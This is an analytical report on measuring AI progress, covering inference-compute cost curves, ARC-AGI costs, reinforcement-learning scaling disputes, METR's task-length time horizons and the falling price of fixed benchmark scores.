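Ord describes three ways in which a new model can improve on an old curve. It can shift the curve left, so that every score costs less by the same factor. It can make the curve steeper, so that each gain in the score takes a smaller multiple of compute, or it can raise the plateau where the curve levels off. Suppose an old model scores 20 percent for $1, gains 30 points with every tenfold increase in cost, and levels off at 80 percent:

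| Change to the old curve | Cost of 50 percent | Cost of 80 percent | Cost of 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 | $100 | out of reach |
| Three times cheaper throughout | $3.30 | $33 | out of reach |
| Twice as steep from $1 onward | $3.20 | $10 | out of reach |
| Plateau raised to 95 percent | $10 | $100 | $215 |

If a curve shifts left, the cost of reaching each score falls by the same proportion. If its slope becomes steeper, the proportion saved grows with the score, and the savings on hard problems can be enormous. Ord gives the example of alpha-beta pruning, which lets game-playing programs skip useless moves. At best, it halves the exponent in the number of positions searched, so a search of a million positions becomes a search of a thousand. Raising the plateau matters most to people who need scores above the old one, which were previously unattainable at any cost.

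Slopes are comparable only over the same range of scores, because an S-curve is steepest in the middle. Ord may also undervalue a shift to the left. A single threefold saving is modest, but such savings compound from year to year, and his own forecast for o3 relied on them.

### o3 on ARC-AGI

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports the o3 preview's results on 100 private puzzles at two compute settings. With 6 samples per puzzle, it scored 75.7 percent at an estimated $26 per puzzle. With 1,024 samples and 172 times the compute, it scored 87.5 percent at an estimated $4,560 per puzzle. Both prices are revised figures, and Ord used about $3,000 for the higher setting. He estimated that paying a person would cost $3 per puzzle, while ARC Prize estimated $5. Two people who tried the benchmark's original private puzzles scored 97 and 98 percent, according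 to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

The last 11.8 points therefore came at about 5 points per tenfold increase in compute. That is close to o1's rate on AIME when voting among 64 answers (74 to 83 percent), and far below the 30 points per tenfold increase in OpenAI's chart. The approaching ceiling accounts for only part of the difference. In log-odds, o3 gained about 0.36 per tenfold increase, while o1 gained about 1.4 as it climbed from 20 to 80 percent. The o3 figure is uncertain because it comes from only 100 puzzles, but even the top of its 95 percent interval is about half of o1's figure.

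Ord then estimated how long it would take for the cost of the expensive score to fall. Better algorithms were cutting the compute needed by a factor of 3 a year, and the price of compute was falling by a factor of 1.4 a year, so the total cost was falling roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, five years would cut the cost by a factor of 1,024, from $3,000 to about $3. His best guess was that AI would beat 88 percent at a human price in less than six years, though he warned that rates measured for training might not apply to inference.

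It took about a year and a half at most, so "less than six years" was technically right, but five years was much too long. In December 2025, ARC Prize verified a score of 90.5 percent for GPT-5.2 Pro at $11.64 a puzzle, about 390 times cheaper than its estimate for o3. Claude Opus 4.8 then scored 92.0 percent for $1.04, less than either estimate of a person's pay. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* records 89.0 percent at $0.02 for a model dated July 31, 2026. That is 150,000 times cheaper than Ord's $3,000, a fall that would have taken between eight and nine years at his rate.

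The flatness of o3's curve probably explains much of the error. When a tenfold increase in cost adds only 5 points, a model that scores 10 points higher at every cost can reach the same score for a hundredth of the money. Ord had started from a price that included a great deal of brute force that better models no longer needed. The $26 price of o3's cheaper setting was already within a factor of ten of a person's pay.

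ARC-AGI may also be an unusually favorable case, because its format had been public since 2019 and developers could train on similar puzzles. In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Denain finds that the cost fell much more slowly on the FrontierMath problems. A score of about 27 percent took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. After allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell roughly threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year, so Ord's fourfold rate would have been a decent forecast.

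The first ARC-AGI benchmark is no longer much use for tracking costs at the highest scores, because ten entries in ARC Prize's *Results* are tied at 98.5 percent. The expensive runs are now on ARC-AGI-3, where ARC Prize spent $26,000 testing GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7 percent.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, estimates from the left panel of the o1 chart that 100 times more reinforcement learning raised o1's AIME score from about 33 to 66 percent. That is half the slope of the inference panel, so the same gain needs twice as many tenfold increases. Climbing from 20 to 80 percent would therefore take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, compared with 100 times more inference.

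Ord checked this against later models. A chart from o3's launch shows the AIME score rising from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. He also reasoned that the tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from o1 to o3 should improve scores about as much as giving o1 three times as many tokens, and OpenAI's charts roughly match this. The same threefold ratio appears between o3 and GPT-5, but this is weaker evidence because he had to assume that GPT-5 used another ten times as much reinforcement learning.

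The poor returns from reinforcement learning mattered little while it was cheap. Raising its cost from 1 to 10 percent of the cost of pretraining would add only about 9 percent to the total. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase in spending on reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord believed in October 2025 that the leading companies were close to that point, and that further gains would come mainly from longer reasoning, which users pay for every time.

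Denain agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make use of longer outputs. In his reply for Epoch AI, he disputes the 10,000-fold figure, which rests on slopes read from a few points on axes without numbers. Small errors in the slope change the result a lot because the slope determines an exponent. The rise from 33 to 66 percent is 16.5 points per tenfold increase, which by itself gives a factor of about 4,300. A slope of 20 points would give 1,000.

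The slope can also change. Denain cites a comparison in which one reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of another on similar benchmarks. Doubling the slope would reduce Ord's factor of 10,000 to 100, the same as for inference. The experiments were much smaller than o1's training, so they don't show that the leading companies achieved this. But OpenAI had little reason to economize while reinforcement learning was a small part of its costs, and Denain expects that better algorithms and training tasks have improved the returns since.

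Ord also points out that more reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that they could not do before with any amount of inference. In those cases it raises the level at which performance plateaus, so no increase in inference compute can substitute for it. Ord's slopes describe reasonably well how o1 and o3 improved on one mathematics exam, but they are weak evidence that reinforcement learning in general will stop producing gains.

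### Exchanging training compute for inference compute

Ord estimates that matching one jump between GPT generations, which took about 100 times more pretraining, would take a million times more reinforcement learning. The estimate depends on his assumption that 100 times more pretraining improves performance as much as about 1,000 times more inference. He squares the 1,000 because, on a logarithmic compute axis, performance rises half as steeply with reinforcement learning as with inference.

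Ruiloba Portilla (2026) estimates a similar rate in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. A model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, or 25 times as much, to reach the same performance. Villalobos and Atkinson had earlier estimated 1 to 2 orders of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla's analysis comes from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose governance team has proposed an international cap on training compute. Such a cap would achieve less if developers could easily make up for it with inference.

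The main worked example gives a lower number. To score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with ten times as many operations needed 111,300. The ratio is about 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. The ratio in compute is lower still if the models with less training are also smaller, because each of their tokens then takes fewer operations.

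This uncertainty also affects Ord's figure of one million. Even if his slopes for reinforcement learning are exactly right, the figure would be 10,000 at 1 order of magnitude of inference per order of training, and 100 million at 2 orders.

Whether the exchange is worth making depends on how much people use the model. Suppose a developer would spend $1 billion on training and another $1 billion on inference over the model's lifetime. At Ruiloba Portilla's rate of 25, cutting the training budget tenfold saves $900 million but raises the inference bill to $25 billion. If the expected inference bill were only $10 million, the same cut would add $240 million to it, and the developer would save $660 million overall.

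The exchange also eventually stops working, because scores level off as the number of tokens grows. In the data that Ruiloba Portilla collected, models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget, and the rate varied by task. OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day, and the larger had used about nine times the training compute. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the larger model gained about five times as much per extra token. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer service, the smaller model gained more.

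## Measuring progress by the length of tasks AI can finish

Researchers can also measure progress by how long a task can be before a model usually fails. This length has no natural maximum, and it can grow quickly while accuracy on short tasks barely changes.

### Why the last few percentage points matter

Suppose a task takes *n* steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p* regardless of what happened before, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. The model then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. Setting this equal to a target success rate *s* and solving for *n* gives the longest task the model can do at that rate:

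*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*

| Accuracy per step (percent) | 90 | 99 | 99.9 | 99.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps at 50 percent success | 7 | 69 | 693 | 6,931 |
| Steps at 95 percent success | less than 1 | 5 | 51 | 513 |
| Steps at 99 percent success | less than 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 percent adds less than one percentage point but makes the tasks a model can finish ten times longer. For an accurate model, the number of steps it can complete with a 50 percent chance of success is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles that length.

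Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that benchmarks of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. Errors accumulate over a long task, but a small cut in the error rate lets a model work for much longer before it fails. In a 2023 debate, the AI researcher Yann LeCun had used similar assumptions to argue that language models were doomed because their errors accumulate.

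In the example from the start of the report, an imaginary model's log-odds rise by 1 each year. If each of its answers is one step of a longer task, its 50 percent length grows from 38 steps in year 4 to 103 in year 5, while its score rises by one percentage point.

The formula doesn't show that error rates will keep halving. If no model can get one step in a thousand right, the 50 percent length can never exceed 693 steps. A benchmark's error rate also isn't quite the same as the error rate per step. Some of the last few percent of errors may come from wrong answer keys, and matching those keys doesn't help a model finish longer tasks.

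### Testing the formula

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of several common five-letter words. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

The first tests used open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, although their accuracy on the first step was nearly the same.

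A model with a constant accuracy of 99 percent would have lasted for 69 turns. The models did worse because their accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns shown to the models. Even with every earlier answer corrected, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, which suggests that long inputs themselves reduce accuracy. The more wrong answers the researchers planted in the record, the further accuracy fell, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters nearly overcame the problem with long inputs but still made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones.

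The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same whether the record of earlier turns was full of errors or correct.

The last experiment measured how many numbers models could add up in a single turn while giving the correct sum at least 80 percent of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, Grok 4 managed 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If the formula applies, GPT-5 got about 99.99 percent of its steps right and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 99.81 percent. A benchmark of single steps would need about 2,400 questions to detect that difference, even though GPT-5 can handle tasks 18 times longer.

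Sinha and colleagues describe progress on this task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Adding numbers is much tidier than most work, and the formula leaves out two things that matter outside the laboratory.

Models can correct their mistakes. A model that gets 99 percent of its steps right and repairs nine in ten of its errors before they do damage does as well as a model that gets 99.9 percent right and never checks its work. Better checking can therefore let a model finish tasks ten times as long, even if its accuracy on each step stays the same.

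Failures also cluster in certain tasks. Suppose a model gets 99.9 percent of the steps right on half of all tasks and 90 percent on the other half. Its average accuracy is about 95 percent, for which the formula gives a 50 percent length of 13 steps, but the true figure is about 33. At 500 steps the model still succeeds on 30 percent of tasks, while the formula gives practically zero. Single-step accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how long a task a model can finish, and it is better to measure that length directly.

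### How METR measures task length

METR's measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, METR collects tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do them as quickly as possible. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29 percent of the tasks had no valid human times, so METR uses an expert's value for those.

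Each model then attempts every task several times, with tools and a scaffold. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

success rate = σ(β(ln *h* − ln *t*))

*t* is the length of the task, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and the success rate is 50 percent, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. The formula has the same form as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Ho and colleagues inferred each benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores, while METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. METR's scale therefore has units anyone can understand, but it assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI.

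A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the model works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model can do whatever an employee does in two hours, because METR timed people who were new to each task, much like a freelancer on the first day. Someone who knew the project would often be faster.

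Horizons also vary by field. METR found similar exponential trends outside software, but the horizons themselves had very different lengths. Some of those comparisons are rough because some benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to determine both *h* and β. In such cases, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) assumes a typical β and warns of large errors when the horizon is far from the benchmark's median task length.

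### The trend and its doubling time

The first four estimates below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026. The last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Release | 50 percent horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
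| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

When METR published the first version in March 2025, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On the newer tasks, the doubling time is nearly the same for the whole period, at 196 days, but only 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Task length therefore grew 3.6-fold a year over the whole period, 6.9-fold a year since 2023 and about 17-fold a year since 2024.

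Part of that acceleration comes from the change of tasks. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which made the line between them steeper. But growth on the old set also sped up, with a doubling time of 109 days since 2024. The speedup is probably real, but its size depends on which tasks METR included.

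Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for failed human attempts, small numbers of attempts and tasks that nobody had completed. The doubling time never moved by more than 10 percent. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that doubles the length of every task doubles every horizon but leaves the growth rate unchanged. An error that grows with task length would change the growth rate. If METR's harder tasks attracted stronger professionals, for example, the human times for those tasks would be too short, and METR has not published the data needed to check this.

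Equal ratios of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian used METR's results for 26 models to fit a flexible curve of task difficulty against the time humans need. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of time outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential trend. But GPT-4's horizon was near the start of the flat stretch, so growth over the next year or two probably took less improvement than the same growth would take today.

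### From compute to task length

Dates show how quickly horizons grew but not what the growth cost in compute. Combining two of Ho and colleagues' results gives a rough answer. They found that a model's time horizon *H*, in minutes, is related to its capability *C* on their scale by approximately

*H* = exp(3.69*C* − 4.58)

This gives 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 and about three hours for GPT-5, reasonably close to METR's current estimates of 3.5 minutes and 3.6 hours. Their other formula, *C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*, relates capability to training compute *F*, with *b* standing for algorithms and data. Substituting it into the first gives

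*H* = e^(3.69*b* − 4.58) × *F*^(3.69*k*)

With the average *k* of 0.168, from three families of Llama models, the exponent is 0.62. Ten times as much training compute therefore makes the feasible task about four times longer, and doubling the length takes about three times the compute. Capability on Ho and colleagues' scale rises only with the logarithm of compute. Task length rises as a power of compute, though still with diminishing returns because the exponent is below 1.

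The exponent is quite uncertain. The Llama family with the lowest *k* gives 0.44 and the one with the highest gives 0.74, so with ten times the compute, a model might finish tasks 2.8 to 5.5 times longer. This range leaves out the error in the 3.69 figure. None of the Llama models used to estimate *k* was a reasoning model, while most of the models with long horizons are. The exponent is probably higher for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes than for longer ones, because of the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found.

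The calculation also holds algorithms and data fixed, which no developer does. If compute grows fivefold a year, the tasks AI can finish become 2.7 times as long. Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress, a rise in *b* of 0.297 a year, multiplies their length by another 3.0. The combined growth is 8.1-fold a year, or a doubling every 121 days, close to METR's 131 days since 2023. The match shows that the estimates are consistent, but it isn't independent evidence, because Ho and colleagues fitted the 3.69 to METR's own horizons. It is also weak evidence of how much of the growth comes from compute. With the lowest *k*, fivefold compute growth would only double the length of tasks each year, and better methods would have to account for the rest.

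### A scale without a ceiling, measured with tasks that have one

Tasks can be any length, but METR can only test models on the tasks in its set. The 2026 set has 228 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and only 31 take 8 hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those 31 and estimated how long the others take. If a model solved every task, the best-fitting horizon would be infinite, just as a perfect benchmark score has infinite log-odds.

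The estimates were already becoming unstable at 12 hours. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extends to 66 hours, more than twice the length of the longest task. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally and called the task set nearly saturated.

In March 2026, METR published a note on how far the results depend on the choice of analysis, after the correction of a modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the longest-horizon model at the time:

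| Analysis | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.0 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 hours | over 2 hours |
| The same β for every model | 8.4 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 0.9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5.3 hours | 1.0 hours |

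In the second row, giving a model credit for more tasks surprisingly lowers its horizon by a quarter. This happens because the logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks. Models occasionally fail those tasks, and the fit can account for the failures only by flattening the whole curve. A flatter curve crosses 50 percent at a longer task length and 80 percent at a shorter one. With no tasks beyond 30 hours to constrain the other end of the curve, a few errors on trivial tasks can add hours to the horizon.

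Private tasks matter because models could have seen the public ones in training, though Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Most of the difference came from a few machine-learning optimization tasks, which Opus 4.6 seems especially good at. The difference may therefore have more to do with the small number of long tasks than with contamination.

The adjustment for task lengths is the least certain. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert estimates are within a factor of four. In noisy data the longest values tend to be overestimates, so many of the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR recorded. Correcting for this could lower the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 0 to 60 percent.

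Almost all the alternatives give estimates within the original confidence interval, and METR considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of them. But most of the alternatives give lower estimates, so 12 hours was more likely too high than too low. The version with the same β for every model best predicted the results of tasks METR had left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this and got better predictions with their flexible curve.

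On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the model's result as at least 16 hours. According to Nguyen and Fithian, this was the last point in the series. Anyone who looked at the chart in the autumn of 2026 would have seen no progress since May because, as with a saturated benchmark, the tasks could not reliably measure further improvement.

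METR added new tasks on November 20. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on abilities that matter for AI research, and its full title adds that these are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the additions include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

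Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. One asked them to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Another asked them to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Both tasks require judgment that no program can check, which makes them harder to use in reinforcement learning. It is also harder to measure them by how long people take, so adding longer tasks to the chart won't by itself make it cover this kind of work.

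### Half the time is not often enough

Few employers would hand a day's work to someone who fails at it half the time. The horizon at higher success rates is much shorter, and METR's formula gives it for any success rate *p*:

*h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours at 50 percent success and about 70 minutes at 80 percent. Extending the same curve gives about 5 minutes at 95 percent and 20 seconds at 99 percent. Using the same β for every model gives 15 minutes and 2 minutes instead. The two methods' estimates differ by a factor of 1.4 at 50 percent but by a factor of more than 6 at 99 percent, so neither 99 percent figure is reliable.

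METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, partly because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. METR's March note cites research suggesting that people fail 0.5 to 1 percent of trivial tasks, so some people might barely reach 99 percent at any task length.

METR's main reply is that the 50 and 80 percent horizons have followed very similar trends, and it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. If so, requiring more reliability delays when AI can do a given task but doesn't change the growth rate. If horizons double every 131 days, the tenfold gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons of Opus 4.6 is a delay of about 14 months, and the gap between 50 and 99 percent would be about three or four years, depending on which β is right.

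A 50 percent success rate can also be enough when the results are easy to check, because the user can retry after a failure. But METR's data show that repeated tries at the same task are not independent, so seven tries do not give the 99 percent chance of at least one success that independence would imply. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying can help only with the mixed third, so it would raise the share of tasks solved to about two-thirds, however many tries the user made. A user who learns which tasks are in the reliable third can delegate those with some confidence.

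The difference between METR's tasks and real work may be a bigger problem than the success rate. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons derived from METR's scale with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal use of AI. At 80 percent success, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated those horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than taking them directly from METR's measurements, so errors in the conversion could account for some of the gap.

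A constant 33-fold gap would mean a delay of less than two years at METR's growth rate since 2023. But Naam also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. Four months of data from one company can't establish a growth rate. If the difference in growth rates lasts, though, METR's reply would fail for this kind of work, since it depends on the different horizons growing at the same pace.

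## Separating the cost of the best model from the cost of a fixed score

A time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can finish, but not the cost of finishing them. Whether that cost is rising or falling depends on the model and the task. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, describes two trends in tension. Reasoning models do better as people spend more on running them, while the cost of any given level of performance falls quickly.

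### Two costs that move in opposite directions

The cost at fixed performance is the lowest price at which any model reaches a given score. The cost at the frontier is what it costs to run the best model of the day on the hardest tasks it can do. This imaginary price list contains both:

| Score | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | $1 | $0.10 | $0.01 |
| 70 percent | out of reach | $5 | $0.50 |
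| 85 percent | out of reach | out of reach | $25 |

Every score gets ten times cheaper each year, but a user who always buys the best score available still pays $1, then $5, then $25. AI is getting cheaper if we track the price of a fixed score, even as this user's bills rise.

In year 1, going from 50 to 70 percent multiplies the cost by 50, which is the tenfold fall multiplied by the fivefold rise. In general, if a fixed score gets *d* times cheaper each year and the record score gets *r* times more expensive, this year's record costs *d* × *r* times what last year's record costs now. For a given *r*, a faster fall in prices therefore means that returns diminish more steeply at any one date, so fast-falling prices are not evidence against steep diminishing returns.

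### What a price comparison has to hold constant

A lower price per token doesn't make a task cheaper if the model uses enough extra tokens to offset it. If the price per token falls tenfold and the model uses 30 times as many, the task costs three times as much. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the price of reaching a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. That estimate is hard to interpret because it used dollars per million tokens, which leaves out the growing length of models' answers.

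Failed attempts cost money too. METR (2026), in a note that defines several measures of an agent's ability, includes the "cost of pass" proposed by Mehmet Hamza Erol and colleagues:

cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

METR recommends counting all costs, not only the bill for the model. Doing so can change which model is cheaper. A model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $2 per success, while one that costs $3 per attempt and succeeds 95 percent of the time costs $3.16. If a person also has to spend $10 worth of time checking each attempt, the first model costs $22 per success and the second $13.68.

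The formula also assumes that repeated attempts are independent, but METR's data on GPT-5 contradict this. If a model always fails a task, retrying it costs money without producing a success.

Researchers can see list prices, but as Zhu notes, large customers often pay less through bulk discounts, private contracts or cheaper rates for delayed work. Providers may also sell below cost to win customers, in which case a falling price partly reflects subsidies from investors. Comparing list prices over time is still informative if discounts and subsidies stay about the same, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

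### How fast a fixed score gets cheaper

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of running whole benchmarks. It multiplied the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's tests by the lowest list price from any provider, taken from archived price pages from April 2024 to November 2025. It then used a linear regression to predict the logarithm of the cost from the date and the log-odds of the score. The date's coefficient gives the yearly change in cost at a constant score.

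Their main results cover models on the price-performance frontier, meaning that no earlier model was both better and cheaper. The mathematics benchmark is a practice version of AIME, the olympiad qualifying exam.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost, frontier models | 90 percent interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 times |
| AIME practice exam | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 times |
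| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32 | 1.6 times |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize this as costs falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The SWE-bench estimate rests on only 13 data points, and its interval includes cost increases.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, help separate the effect of better technology on prices from that of shrinking profit margins. Many companies compete to run them, so their prices should stay close to the cost of the hardware. For open-weight models on the frontier, the price of a given score fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7 on the AIME exam. Hardware costs fell by about 30 percent a year, which leaves a factor of roughly 3 from better algorithms, including better training data. When proprietary models are included, shrinking margins may account for much of the faster fall on AIME, but for little of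 the fall on GPQA Diamond.

The fall in prices for open-weight models, by a factor of more than four per year, is probably not due to subsidies. Companies that host these models have little reason to sell below cost for long, since their customers can easily move to a competitor.

The newest large estimate shows a faster decline. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, finds that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. It uses five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. For each score and date, it looks for the cheapest way to reach the score across models, reasoning settings and token budgets, so the estimate includes savings from using fewer tokens as well as from lower prices per token.

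The best-known example is a score of 75 percent on GPQA Diamond. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) put the cost of reaching this score at $0.30 per question in January 2025, using a model from OpenAI's o3 series. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold fall. That is about 80-fold a year, far above the report's average of 13-fold, which would have lowered the price to only about $0.006 after 18 months.

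Part of the difference comes from how recently models first reached the score. The cost of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year on average when models first reach it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors catch up. The first model to reach a score may also use more compute than it needs to, as o3 did on ARC-AGI with 1,024 samples per puzzle.

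Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern when they grouped models by score. On GPQA Diamond, costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest-scoring group and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. A forecast that a capability will get 13 times cheaper next year is therefore probably too optimistic if the capability is two years old, and may be too cautious if it is new.

The rate also varies by subject. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics benchmarks and 7- to 10-fold on game puzzles. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. Denain's estimate of a threefold fall on FrontierMath between April and December 2025 came from a single score, so it may not describe the whole benchmark.

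In Epoch AI's comparison with other technologies, AI costs appear to have fallen four times faster than those of DNA sequencing and 18 times faster than those of lithium batteries. But the AI measurements begin in 2023, and TechSpot notes that the earlier figures are partly extrapolated. A short period of intense investment in a new technology will tend to show a faster rate of decline than an average over several decades.

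### Contamination and distillation

When cost is measured by the cheapest model that reaches a score, a single cheap model with an inflated score can distort the result. If 20 small models that weren't trained on the benchmark's questions score below 75 percent, and one that was trained on them passes, that one determines the measured cost.

Distillation can lower the price of a benchmark score more than the price of the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. A developer trains a small model to imitate the answers and reasoning of a large one, which is a legitimate way to make AI cheaper. But Denain, writing for Epoch AI, observes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle overall and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. A small model may match a large one on GPQA Diamond but do worse on the unfamiliar scientific questions that a customer wants answered.

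These effects change the yearly rate only if they grow over time. Suppose that benchmarks measured cheap models accurately in 2023, but that by 2026 contamination and distillation let a model reach any given score at a tenth of the cost of having the ability itself. Over those three years, this bias would multiply the apparent yearly fall in cost by about 2.2, so the true rate would be about 6-fold a year instead of 13-fold. The tenfold bias is invented, but the example suggests that costs would still be falling rapidly even if the bias were large.

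The size of the bias is unknown. Zhu's test of flagged benchmarks can't determine it, because the test uses a price index built differently from Epoch AI's.

A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's summary raises a different objection, that the cost of a benchmark answer is only part of the cost of finished work, which also includes retries, software around the model and a person who approves the result. If checking an answer costs $2, the fall from $0.30 to $0.0004 reduces the total by only 13 percent, from $2.30 to $2.00. The reader is right that the cost of finished work will often fall much more slowly than the cost of an answer, although better models may also need less checking.

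### Rising costs at the frontier

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching a fixed score fell, while in the same data the cost of running the best model of the day rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Record-setting models were often larger and reasoned at greater length, which raised costs more than falling prices per token reduced them. Some models cost thousands of dollars to run on SWE-bench Verified.

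Multiplying the two rates gives a rough idea of how steeply returns diminished. If a fixed score got 5 to 10 times cheaper each year and the record got 3 to 18 times more expensive, each year's record cost about 15 to 180 times as much as it then cost to match the previous year's record. The true figure may be higher, because prices fell fastest for the highest scores.

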